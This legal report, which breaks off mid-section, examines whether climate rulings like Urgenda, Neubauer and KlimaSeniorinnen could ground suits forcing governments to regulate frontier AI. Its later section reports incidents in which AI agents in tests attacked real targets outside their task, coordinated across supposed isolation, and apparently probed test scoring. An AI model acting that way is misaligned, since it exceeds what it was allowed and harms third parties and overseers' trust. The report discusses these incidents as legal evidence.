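# Suing governments to regulate frontier AI: the Urgenda and Neubauer model in national courts

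## What is a lawsuit over government inaction, and has anyone brought one about AI risk?

In a lawsuit over government inaction, people ask a court to order a state to protect them from a danger caused largely by others. Two climate rulings made such cases famous. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the Dutch state cut greenhouse gas emissions by more than the government had planned. The claimants were Urgenda, an environmental organisation, and almost nine hundred citizens. In April 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published its decision in *Neubauer*, named after one of the young complainants. It found part of the federal climate act unconstitutional because the act left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030.

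A few legal scholars now ask whether courts could use the same reasoning to make a government regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They worry about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control and causing deaths on a huge scale.

*Climate Change on Trial* (Rodríguez-Garavito, 2025) counts 467 climate cases with a human rights argument between 2005 and 2024, in 50 national courts and 13 regional or international bodies. Claimants filed 93 percent of them from 2015 on. The count is broad because it includes any case whose petition or ruling mentions both "climate change" and "rights". Most of the cases target states. An earlier study, *Litigating the Climate Emergency* (Rodríguez-Garavito, 2021), found that all but 22 of the 148 cases filed between 2015 and the end of 2021 targeted governments.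 These figures measure filings rather than outcomes, and the suits like Urgenda's that claimants brought in fourteen countries had mixed results.

### Rights against interference and duties to protect

The older and more familiar kind of right forbids the state to do certain things, such as censor a newspaper, search a house without legal grounds, or kill. Lawyers call this a negative right, or a right against state interference. A positive obligation is a state's legal duty to act to protect people, including from dangers that private persons or companies create.

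AI companies already rely on rights against government interference. In spring 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), the company made six constitutional claims, arguing among other things that developing a model is an "expressive act" which the state may not reshape. If xAI is right, the judge has the fairly simple job of forbidding Colorado to enforce the law, and doesn't have to work out what a good AI law would look like.

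In 1991, experts warned that methane could explode at a rubbish tip beside slum houses on the edge of Istanbul. It exploded in 1993, and 39 people died. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life because the authorities had known of the danger and done too little about it.

Judges are more reluctant to enforce duties like this one. At the tip, the city could have vented the gas, closed the site or moved the families. Each option would have cost money and affected other people, and elected bodies normally make such choices in a democracy. A claimant also has to show that the missing measure would have made a difference. It is also hard to say when inaction becomes illegal, because every state leaves many dangers partly unregulated and there is no specific order to challenge, as there is when a state censors a newspaper.

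Expertise is also an issue. In August 2026, India's Supreme Court disposed of a petition on the state's own use of AI, remarking "We are not the experts", National Herald reported in *SC asks Centre to examine proposals for regulating high-risk AI systems*.

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with these difficulties by keeping the duty modest. In the cases where it has set out a test, it asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to life, and whether they then took the reasonable steps within their power. The state can usually choose which measures to take. Even so, the Istanbul families went to court after the explosion, while anyone suing to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to do so before it happened.

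A claimant suing over frontier AI has little choice but to rely on a positive obligation, since private companies build most of the models. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life's ban on arbitrary killing reaches only state agents, so an obligation that also covers private developers must come from the state's positive duty to protect life. They argue that states already have such an obligation under the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental law that states should not postpone protective measures for lack of scientific certainty when the damage may be irreversible. They think extinction through AI fits that description, although they accept that scientists disagree about how probable it is.

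The main question is whether precaution requires a state to regulate or only allows it to. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge the weaker reading, on which precaution only justifies rules that a government has chosen to make. The trade rulings they discuss under that reading, on asbestos and on hormones in beef, come from disputes in which public authorities had to defend their restrictions on a product. Such rulings would help a government defend AI regulation against a challenge from industry, but they do much less for a citizen whose government does not want to regulate. That citizen needs the stronger reading, which is contested.

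### The European Convention on Human Rights

The rubbish tip case and *Urgenda* both rest on the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The Council is separate from the European Union and has more members.

Two of the treaty's articles matter most here. Article 2 begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, their home and their correspondence. The judges have read duties to protect people into both articles, even though Article 8's second paragraph mentions only interference by a public authority and so seems, on its face, only to limit what the state may do. They rely heavily on Article 8 in pollution cases, where fumes or noise may ruin people's health and homes without killing anybody.

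Lawyers often call the European Court of Human Rights "Strasbourg", after the city where it sits. Applicants must first use the remedies available in their own country, and then have four months from the final national decision to apply. A judgment binds the state that lost but does not strike down its laws. The government must repair the breach itself, and a committee of the member governments supervises this.

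National judges also apply the Convention themselves, and its weight depends on the country. Dutch courts may not review acts of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they must set aside a statute that conflicts with a directly binding treaty right. In Germany the Convention ranks only as a federal statute, and the Constitutional Court reviews laws against the Basic Law, the German constitution, which it interprets in light of the Convention. This is why *Urgenda* is a Convention case and *Neubauer* is mainly a constitutional one.

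National courts can also rule first, as the Dutch judges did in 2019, before the European Court of Human Rights had decided a climate case. That court's first climate ruling came in 2024 and, as Rodríguez-Garavito recounts, found Switzerland's climate policy inadequate in a case about elderly women particularly vulnerable to extreme heat. So someone suing over AI would not have to wait for the European court to rule on AI, at least in a country whose judges are willing to extend the existing case law.

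### Standing, judicial review and framework cases

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. If a city closes a playground, a parent whose child plays there can probably challenge the decision, but someone across the country who dislikes playground closures in general probably cannot. Requiring plaintiffs to be particularly affected keeps courts from becoming forums for general debate, but it fits badly with dangers that threaten everybody, because no one is affected more than anyone else. Some legal systems relax the requirement for organisations or for suits in the public interest.

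In judicial review, a court checks whether a public authority has acted within the law. At least in principle, it does not judge whether the authority chose wisely. For example, if a town refuses a café permission to put tables on the pavement without hearing the owner's side, a court can cancel the refusal and tell the town to decide again, but it will not normally grant the permit itself. In some countries, including Germany, judges can also review legislation.

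Anyone in Germany may file a constitutional complaint, an application to the Constitutional Court alleging that public authority has violated a fundamental right, but getting the court to review one is hard. According to *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026), an interview with the lawyer Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), 4,722 were filed the previous year, and the court accepted only a small share for decision.

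A framework case is a suit that challenges a government's overall policy on a problem rather than a single decision. A father who sues because the town refused a traffic light outside his son's school has an ordinary case, but he would have a framework case if he argued that the whole national road safety plan falls short of the state's duty to protect life. *Urgenda* was a framework case, and a more recent suit comes close to being one. On 30 November 2026 the German environmental group BUND announced a constitutional complaint against three laws, on heating, gas power plants and carbon storage. Rhein-Zeitung's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* reports that the complainants say the laws together undermine Germany's goal of climate neutrality by 2045.

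The claimant in a framework case needs a benchmark against which a judge can measure the government's whole policy. According to Rodríguez-Garavito, climate claimants took the goals of the Paris Agreement and the findings of the UN's climate panel as their benchmark, then used human rights law to hold the government to it. Without human rights law there would have been little to enforce, because the agreement lets each state set its own non-binding target. A claimant on AI would have to find a benchmark somewhere else.

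### Three kinds of AI suit

Many people have already sued over AI, but most of these suits are against companies. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a wave of American suits over chatbots that allegedly inspired violence. Some plaintiffs want to stop the technology before it does more harm. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes asking a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate safety measures. In November 2026 several nonprofits sued five developers in San Francisco to halt work on advanced systems, as one of the plaintiffs announced in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). A suit against a government might have a similar aim, but different law would apply.

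Other suits challenge the state's own use of algorithms. The GFF, for instance, won a ruling from the German Constitutional Court against automated data analysis by the police, which four German states currently run with help from the American company Palantir. Claimants in these suits rely on the familiar right against interference, because the state itself is doing what they object to.

This report covers suits against a state for failing to regulate others. The claimant argues that private developers are creating a grave danger, that the state has a positive obligation to control it, and that existing law is inadequate.

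### Has anyone sued a government over catastrophic AI risk?

Apparently no one has asked a court to order a government to regulate catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A limited search up to early December 2026 found no such case.

The closest case was in India. On 30 November 2026 its Supreme Court refused to hear an advocate's petition for protection against covert manipulation by social media and AI systems, saying the matter was one for government policy, as Hindustan Times' *SC rejects PIL seeking recognition of mental sovereignty as fundamental right* (2026) reported. The petition concerned the regulation of private companies and rested on the constitutional right to life and personal liberty, according to Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Refuses To Entertain Plea Against Algorithmic Manipulation By Social Media* (2026). But the harm it described was the loss of mental independence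 rather than mass death.

A columnist for the German newspaper taz looked for such a case in autumn 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. *Gefahren von Künstlicher Intelligenz* asks which top-court judgment stands against the possible end of the world. The answer the columnist got was product liability, with a comparison to trucks sold with faulty brakes and a reference to a new liability statute due in December. The columnist objected that a claim would still require a surviving plaintiff, a judge and a functioning state.

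American critics of the AI industry complain about government inaction, but they sue the companies. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* links these lawsuits to government inaction, reporting that the Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation and that states and private groups have turned to suing developers to force changes. A non-lawyer's blog post, *the ai x risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, treats preventing rogue AI as obviously a job for government, yet considers only suits against developers.

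The idea has at least come up in the Netherlands. A lecture notice in the legal journal NJB describes a worldwide turn to the courts over existential crises, including AI and the climate emergency, and raises the question of what role human rights should play. The legal theory is also new. In a 2025 article, Druzin and colleagues reported a gap in the literature on whether states have any international obligation to address AI as an existential risk.

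The negative finding is more reliable for some countries than for others. The search covered English and German sources, with separate checks only for India and Germany. It did not cover Dutch, French, Spanish or Portuguese sources. These gaps matter because Urgenda was litigated in Dutch, and several of the Latin American courts most open to rights-based climate claims work in Spanish or Portuguese. A supreme court judgment ordering a government to regulate frontier AI would almost certainly have made the English-language news, but a petition pending in a lower court in Bogotá or Brasília might not have.

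## How did the Dutch Supreme Court reach its emissions order in Urgenda?

*Urgenda* is a useful first case for anyone who wants a court to make a government act against a danger, because the Dutch judges ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. No court had ordered a state to reduce its emissions before, according to *The “Strongest” Climate Ruling Yet* (Spier, 2020). Three courts in a row backed the order between 2015 and 2019, though the first relied on different law from the other two.

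### One order, two legal grounds

In a letter to the government in November 2012, Urgenda demanded an emissions cut of at least 25 percent, and it issued a summons a year later, according to Linklaters' *Climate Litigation*. The state accepted that climate change was dangerous, that it had to help reduce emissions, and that a cut of 80 to 95 percent was necessary by 2050, but it disagreed with Urgenda about the pace. The government was working towards 20 percent by 2020, the EU's target for its members as a whole, and planned to speed up afterwards. Urgenda asked for 40 percent, or at least 25.

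In June 2015 The Hague District Court (2015) rejected most of Urgenda's legal grounds. The judges found no enforceable duty towards Urgenda in the environmental clause of the Dutch constitution, the UN climate treaty or EU law. They also held that Urgenda could not rely directly on the ECHR, because Article 34 allows complaints only from victims of a violation, and a foundation cannot itself suffer physical harm or lose a home.

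That left ordinary Dutch tort law, under which anyone, including the state, acts unlawfully by falling short of an unwritten standard of proper care. To find the standard, the judges turned to a 1965 ruling known as *Kelderluik* ("cellar hatch"), in which a customer fell through a hatch that a deliveryman had left open in an Amsterdam café. The test from that case weighs the likelihood and gravity of an accident against the difficulty of preventing it. Dangerous climate change was likely and grave, and the state had not argued that deeper cuts would burden it unduly. The judges therefore ordered a 25 percent cut, but refused to go higher because the state had some discretion. Human rights had a smaller role. They helped the court interpret the state's other obligations, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Court rules Netherlands must take more action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions*.

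The state appealed on 29 grounds. Urgenda cross-appealed on one, the refusal to let it invoke the ECHR, and that ground changed the legal basis of the case. The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) held in paragraphs 35 and 36 that Article 34 governs only access to the European Court of Human Rights. Dutch law determines who may sue in a Dutch court, and since residents can rely on Articles 2 and 8 there, an organisation acting for them can too. The Court of Appeal found that the state had breached both articles, upheld the order and left the tort question undecided.

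The Convention helped Urgenda because Dutch judges must apply binding treaty rights (Articles 93 and 94 of the constitution). Article 120 bars judges from testing statutes against the constitution, but Urgenda was challenging a policy target, so the bar did not apply, and it had already won once without the Convention. Still, the Convention gave the judges a stronger answer to the state's objection that courts must not make climate policy. The Court of Appeal could reply that the constitutional system obliged it to apply Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention (paragraph 69). Under tort law, it would have had to defend an unwritten standard that judges had developed themselves.

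The state then appealed to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), which ruled on 20 December 2019. In this last stage, called cassation, the judges check whether the lower court applied the law properly and gave comprehensible reasons, but they do not reopen the facts. This helped Urgenda a lot, because the state had left the most alarming facts uncontested, including the claim that inadequate climate policy would lead to hundreds of thousands of victims in Western Europe alone in the second half of the century.

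### From a known danger to a duty to act

The state's main argument on the Convention was that climate change is too general a danger for Articles 2 and 8 to cover. Its causes are global, it threatens everyone, and most of the harm lies decades ahead. European case law refers to a "real and immediate" risk, and a flood in 2060 would not normally be called immediate.

In paragraph 5.2.2, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm would not come soon. Article 2 therefore also covers risks that may only materialise in the longer term. The judges cited a case about an explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip, where the danger had existed for years, and a Russian case about mudslides. For Article 8 they cited *Taşkın v. Turkey*, which concerned pollution that might appear only after twenty to fifty years.

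These precedents support the reading to different degrees. The tip could have exploded on any day and the mud could have come with any heavy rain, so both dangers already existed and only their timing was uncertain. The long time horizon comes from *Taşkın*, which concerned private life rather than death. The Supreme Court closed this gap in paragraph 5.2.4 by noting that the duties under the two articles largely overlap for environmental hazards, and it discussed them together from then on.

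In paragraph 5.3, the court set out several rules about the duty. It protects whole populations as well as identifiable people. It also covers preventive measures when nobody can be sure that the danger will materialise, which the court linked to the precautionary principle. Once a real and immediate risk exists, the state must act, but it can choose among suitable measures. Judges may examine whether its policy is consistent and timely, and the state has to supply the evidence. The court quoted *Jugheli v. Georgia*, a case about air pollution from a power plant, in which the Georgian government lost after failing to produce any relevant environmental studies. The duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden, and a state that took reasonable measures has not broken the Convention merely because they failed.

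This establishes only a general duty to take suitable measures. The court relied on two features of the Convention to derive from it a specific duty to cut emissions by 25 percent.

Paragraph 5.4 introduces common ground, meaning broadly accepted science and international standards that courts use to give a human right specific content. The European Court of Human Rights reads the Convention in the light of other international law. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey*, it held that the respondent state need not have ratified every instrument the court consults, as long as the instruments show a shared view in modern societies. Non-binding documents can therefore influence what a Convention right requires.

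In paragraph 5.5, the court discussed Article 13, the right to an effective remedy before a national authority. Such a remedy must be able to prevent or end a violation. The court therefore concluded in paragraph 6.4 that when a duty is vague, judges must look for objective grounds from which to derive a concrete standard.

### Partial responsibility

The court observed in paragraph 5.6.2 that the state would undoubtedly have a duty to counter climate change if climate change were a purely Dutch problem. But the Netherlands emits a tiny share of the world's greenhouse gases, and the state argued that it could not solve the problem alone.

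In paragraph 5.7, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on partial responsibility, the rule that each state must do its own part against a global danger, however small its share. It supported this with the UN climate treaty, which expects every country to act according to its responsibilities and capabilities, and the "no harm" principle, under which states must not cause each other damage. It also quoted the UN International Law Commission's example of several states polluting the same river, where each answers for its own conduct.

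The argument is partly practical, because if one state could excuse itself by pointing to other states' emissions, every state could, and none would be accountable. The Court of Appeal had made this point in paragraph 64 of its ruling, adding that Urgenda could not summon all the world's governments to a Dutch court. It had also held that causation matters less when a claimant seeks an order rather than damages, since a real risk is enough for an order.

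The legal rule also depends on how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. The gas stays there for centuries, and scientists can estimate how much more the world can emit before warming passes a given limit, an amount they call the carbon budget. Every tonne that the Netherlands does not emit leaves a little more of that budget, so the court concluded in paragraph 5.7.8 that "no reduction is negligible". A footnote there cites *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the US Supreme Court took a similar view of small contributions.

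### Why 25 percent

The Supreme Court conceded in paragraph 6 that dividing up the world's emission cuts is in principle a job for politicians. Judges may enforce only the lower limit of a state's fair share, and only in clear-cut cases, so the court had to show that Urgenda was one.

The figure came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In one scenario, developed countries had to emit 25 to 40 percent less in 2020 than in 1990 to keep a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C. Parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted resolutions referring to that range at the climate conferences in Cancún in 2010 and Durban in 2011, and conferences up to Paris in 2015 repeated the need for such cuts (paragraph 7.2). EU institutions had said that a 30 percent cut was necessary. The court concluded that this high degree of agreement was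 common ground, which it had to take into account when applying Articles 2 and 8.

The state replied that the range applied to the developed countries as a group. The court answered in paragraph 7.3 that the climate treaties rest on each state's individual responsibility, and that the state had once read the target that way itself. The Netherlands also had very high emissions per person, and the state had given no reason why a rich country with high emissions should do less than the average of its group.

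The state's own past policy hurt its case the most. Until 2011 the government had aimed to cut emissions by 30 percent by 2020. In October 2009 the environment minister told parliament that developed countries had to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent to stay on a credible path to the 2°C goal. After 2011 the government fell back on the EU's 20 percent target, and it never gave a scientific reason. In court it argued that it could make up the difference after 2020. But under a carbon budget, everything emitted in the meantime counts, so the later cuts have to be steeper. The state had derived its 2030 target by drawing a straight line from its 2050 target. When the Court of Appeal asked it to extend the line back to 2020, it arrived at 28 percent. The Supreme Court noted in paragraph 7.4.6 that, when it came to how it would catch up, the state had said only that there "are certainly possibilities".

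The court turned a scientific range into a legal minimum of 25 percent because the state had not shown that a lower figure could be responsible (paragraph 7.5.1). A government with a worked-out plan for the years after 2020 would have had a better chance, even with the same target.

The dispute was over only about 11 megatonnes of emissions a year, or around 0.02 percent of the world total of some 50 billion tonnes. Dutch emissions in 1990 were roughly 220 megatonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts all greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide, so a 20 percent cut would leave 176 megatonnes a year and a 25 percent cut 165. By 2018 official forecasters projected a cut of 23 percent, with a range of 19 to 27. The state was therefore expected to miss the 25 percent target by some 4 megatonnes, or by 13 at the low end of the range.

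The Court of Appeal found that uncertainty unacceptable given the danger. It was also unimpressed that the forecast cut had grown from the 14 to 17 percent predicted in 2015. Most of the increase came from statisticians revising their estimate of 1990 emissions upwards, which made the same later emissions look like a bigger cut.

### An order to reach a result

Dutch case law forbids courts to order the state to legislate. The state argued that the 25 percent order amounted to this, because many of the possible measures would require new laws.

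In paragraph 8.2 the Supreme Court returned to the two reasons for the ban. Judges should stay out of the political decision whether a particular law is desirable, and they should not make rules that bind people who are not parties to the case. The court held that both reasons apply only to an order to pass legislation with a specific content. A court may therefore order the state to achieve a goal, as long as it leaves the choice of measures to the government and parliament. Here the state could close coal plants, tax fuel, pay farmers to keep fewer cattle or choose other measures.

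The distinction between ordering an emissions target and ordering legislation is smaller than it sounds, because a parliament that must cut emissions by 25 percent can no longer choose 20. Parliament still decides who bears the cost, which voters tend to argue about most. Dutch emissions in 2020 were roughly a quarter below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic.

### The main objections

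Critics can fairly complain that the court made a non-binding target binding. The state had never accepted 25 percent as an obligation, and the only figures that bound it came from the EU. The court acknowledged in paragraph 6.2 that states had, for obvious political reasons, kept the conference agreements from being legally binding. It answered in paragraph 6.3 that the obligation came from the Convention, and that non-binding agreements may still express a very widely supported view of what the Convention requires. The court thus used the target as evidence of the minimum the Convention required. This reasoning is convincing for the Netherlands, which had itself adopted a higher target and dropped it without explanation, but it would be less convincing for a country that had objected to the range from the start.

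The judges also went beyond what the European Court of Human Rights had decided, since it had not yet ruled on climate change or on any other danger with causes and victims all over the world. The Supreme Court acknowledged this in paragraph 5.6.3. It said that Dutch courts must use the same methods of interpretation as the European court, and that the answer was clear enough that it did not need to ask that court for an advisory opinion. It was also short of time, because both parties wanted a judgment before the end of 2019. *Advisory opinion on Cassation* (2019), by the Procurator General at the Dutch Supreme Court, had set out four relevant lines of European case law, including one on preventive protection and one on common ground. No earlier case had combined them in this way, and in 2019 nobody could know whether the European court would agree.

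The most familiar objection to the ruling is that judges made policy. The state had argued before the Court of Appeal that the pace of emission cuts was a choice for the government, which had to balance it against the needs of industry, healthcare, education and defence. In paragraph 8.3, the Supreme Court accepted that this choice belongs to the government and parliament, but added that courts decide whether they have stayed within the law, including the Convention. It called the situation exceptional because the danger was undisputed and action was urgently needed, and its order went no further than the bottom of the accepted range. This reasoning limits the precedent's reach. If the parties had disagreed about the danger, the judges would have had to settle a scientific dispute before determining the state's minimum share.

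### What KlimaSeniorinnen confirmed and changed

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 9 April 2024, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The vote was sixteen to one. An association and four individual women had brought the case, which concerned the effects of extreme heat on elderly women.

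It confirmed the main principles of *Urgenda*. States have a positive obligation to protect people from the serious effects of climate change. Each state is responsible for its own share, even if that share is small. Claimants don't have to prove that the harm would not have happened if their government had acted.

The European Court of Human Rights departed from the Dutch judgment on other points. It decided the case under Article 8 and left open whether Article 2 applied. In discussing Article 2, it described the necessary risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life with some closeness in time, which sounds stricter than the Dutch reading of "immediate". It also declined simply to apply its older pollution cases to climate change, as the Dutch judges had largely done, and developed a separate approach.

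The European court made it very hard for individuals to qualify as victims, and it rejected the four women's complaints because they had not shown that they were affected severely enough. But it allowed the association to sue on behalf of people threatened by climate change. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court had assumed that an organisation like Urgenda could not complain to the European court.

The content of the duty changed most. The European court asked whether a state had a proper framework, with a date for carbon neutrality, interim targets, a carbon budget or an equivalent way to quantify future emissions, and timely measures. It did not prescribe a percentage. States have little discretion in setting such aims but wide discretion in how to reach them. Switzerland had never properly quantified its remaining emissions and had missed an earlier target. As usual, the court left the choice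 of remedy to the state.

A claimant after 2024 therefore has an easier task in one respect, because a missing budget is simpler to prove than an insufficient percentage. But a government may be able to satisfy much of the test with good planning, and the judgment gives national courts less guidance on how ambitious the plan must be.

### The Bonaire judgment

Dutch judges must follow the European court's interpretation of the Convention. On 28 January 2026, the Hague District Court became the first Dutch court on record to apply *KlimaSeniorinnen*, in a case that Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island, had brought against the state over its climate policy. Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026) describes the case.

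The District Court held that the state had breached Article 8 by failing to pursue policies that would limit warming to 1.5°C and by taking too long to protect Bonaire. Before 2023, the state had also failed to inform residents properly or involve them in decisions. Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) reports that the court also found a breach of Article 14, the Convention's ban on discrimination. The state had prepared the European Netherlands for climate change earlier and more systematically than Bonaire, and differences in geography and climate did not justify the unequal treatment.

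The judges used the UN climate treaty and the Paris Agreement as their benchmark for what Article 8 required, much as the Supreme Court had used common ground. According to Cannon, in *Dutch court draws on ICJ advisory opinion to rule the Dutch government*, they also relied on newer advisory opinions about climate change from the International Court of Justice and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.

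The court ordered the state to write absolute emission targets into national legislation within eighteen months and, in the same period, to explain how much the Netherlands may still emit. It also ordered the state to draw up a national adaptation plan that covers Bonaire and carry it out by 2030. The targets must apply to the whole economy and include interim steps up to 2050, but, as Clifford Chance points out, the judges prescribed no figures. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) calls the remedy procedural and dialogue-oriented.

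In *Urgenda*, the Supreme Court set the emissions target and let the state decide whether meeting it required legislation. The Bonaire judges instead ordered the state to put targets into law but let it choose the figures. They reasoned that the ban on orders to legislate covers only orders that spell out specific, generally applicable legislation. This is close to the Supreme Court's wording in paragraph 8.2 of *Urgenda*, but requiring absolute, economy-wide targets in statute already settles part of the law's content, which gives the state an obvious argument against the order. The state announced on 10 April 2026 that it would appeal. Jones Day does not expect a ruling before the end of 2027. If the order's eighteen-month deadline runs from the date of the judgment, it will expire several months before then.

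## Would the reasoning in Urgenda hold for frontier AI?

A Dutch foundation that wanted to sue its government over frontier AI could go to the same courts as Urgenda and rely on the same two articles of the Convention. To win, it would have to show that five premises of the climate judgment also hold for AI:

1. The state knows of a grave danger.
2. The danger threatens the state's own residents.
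3. Each state must do its part, whatever the others do.
4. A widely accepted standard fixes the least that the state must do.
5. The state falls short of that standard and cannot explain why.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands drew on all five in paragraph 8.3.4, where it explained why the case was exceptional. Of the five, the threat to residents is the easiest to argue for AI, and the accepted standard is the hardest.

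### What governments know

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a joint statement at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. The United States, China and the Netherlands were among them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) begins with the benefits of AI, then acknowledges a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to a UK Government press release, the signatories agreed that substantial risks may come from deliberate misuse or from problems in controlling the models. A government that signed the declaration would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned of these risks.

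The Dutch state had admitted much more about climate change than governments did about AI at Bletchley, including that it urgently had to act (paragraph 4.8). The governments at Bletchley called it urgent to understand the risks. In a passage quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), they attributed the dangers partly to abilities that are "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict. A comment in the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* points out that the declaration also does not mention an AI takeover or human extinction. A government could argue that it promised research and has paid for it.

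The *International AI Safety Report*, part of that research, is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and it began as the "State of the Science" report on frontier AI that a minister described to the UK Parliament after the summit. The 2026 edition, to which more than a hundred experts contributed, treats biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control as serious subjects. But it describes disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is, and it recommends no policies. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the contents later. Bengio's team has the final say over its text, so a government can dispute it more easily.

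AI companies have published some of the most alarming evidence themselves. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers the models' abilities and safety tests, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

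The incidents of 2026 would probably impress a judge more. In July, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

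The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 percent. The British government would struggle to deny knowing about this behaviour, since its own institute measured it.

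A judge could conclude from all this that companies sometimes lose control of their models and that the models can help attackers. But there are no known deaths from these incidents, and METR thought the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Several further steps separate these incidents from deaths on a huge scale, and experts dispute each of them. By contrast, at the Istanbul rubbish tip, experts had identified both the site and the gas that could explode.

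They also disagree widely about timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

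The Dutch judges never had to settle a dispute like this, because the state did not contest the science. A government sued over AI would contest the science and bring its own experts. Judges who have to choose between experts tend to defer to the government, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in 2010 in the case of a woman who feared that CERN's particle collider would create black holes. A claimant would therefore do better to rely on dangers that governments have already named, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, than on human extinction.

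### Whether the danger reaches residents

National borders would not stop a virus designed with a model's help. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for an international treaty, argues that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe unless they cooperate.

The Dutch Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that a danger facing everybody was too general for the Convention. In paragraph 5.6.2 it held that a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of the danger materialising was enough to require suitable measures. A claim over frontier AI would be stronger on timing, because the court accepted a danger that lay decades ahead, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face already exist.

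The claimant would have trouble showing that the catastrophe will happen at all. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights required a "sufficiently ascertainable" threat to life, and a government would argue that a threat that depends on a chain of disputed steps does not qualify. Article 8, on private and family life, would help less than it did in the climate cases. Heat and drought already affect people's health and homes, but the possibility of an AI catastrophe has not yet changed anyone's daily life in a way that a court could easily recognise.

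### Doing one's part

The Dutch court based partial responsibility on international law and on the physics of carbon dioxide. The legal part carries over fairly well to frontier AI. Druzin and colleagues cite an opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that applies the "no harm" principle to the right to life. A country where a frontier developer operates is in some ways easier to hold responsible than the Netherlands was, because there are few such countries and each can inspect the companies on its territory.

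The physical part of Urgenda's reasoning does not carry over to frontier AI, because AI has no equivalent of the carbon budget, under which every avoided tonne helps. If five countries control their developers well and a sixth does not, the sixth may release a model that helps someone make a weapon. The other five may have reduced the danger by a lot or by almost nothing, and a country with no developers can contribute even less.

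In *Urgenda*, the state also warned that companies would move production abroad if Dutch rules became too strict. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the state had not shown that it would happen (paragraph 57 of its ruling). A government might be able to show it for AI, since renting computing power abroad is easier than moving a steelworks.

Druzin and colleagues describe companies and countries as trapped in an arms race in which none can slow down alone. They mean this as a reason for international rules, but the government's lawyers could quote it to argue that national rules are pointless. The best reply is in paragraph 5.7.7 of *Urgenda*, where the judges refused to let a state excuse itself by pointing to other states' failings. That reasoning would support a duty to supervise domestic developers and take part in international efforts, but it would not establish how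 strict the supervision has to be.

### The missing standard

The judges in *Urgenda* could order a 25 percent cut because the international figure specified a baseline year, a deadline and a group of countries. Paragraph 6.3 requires a clear, widely supported view of how countries should divide the measures. Three texts on AI might seem to offer a similar standard.

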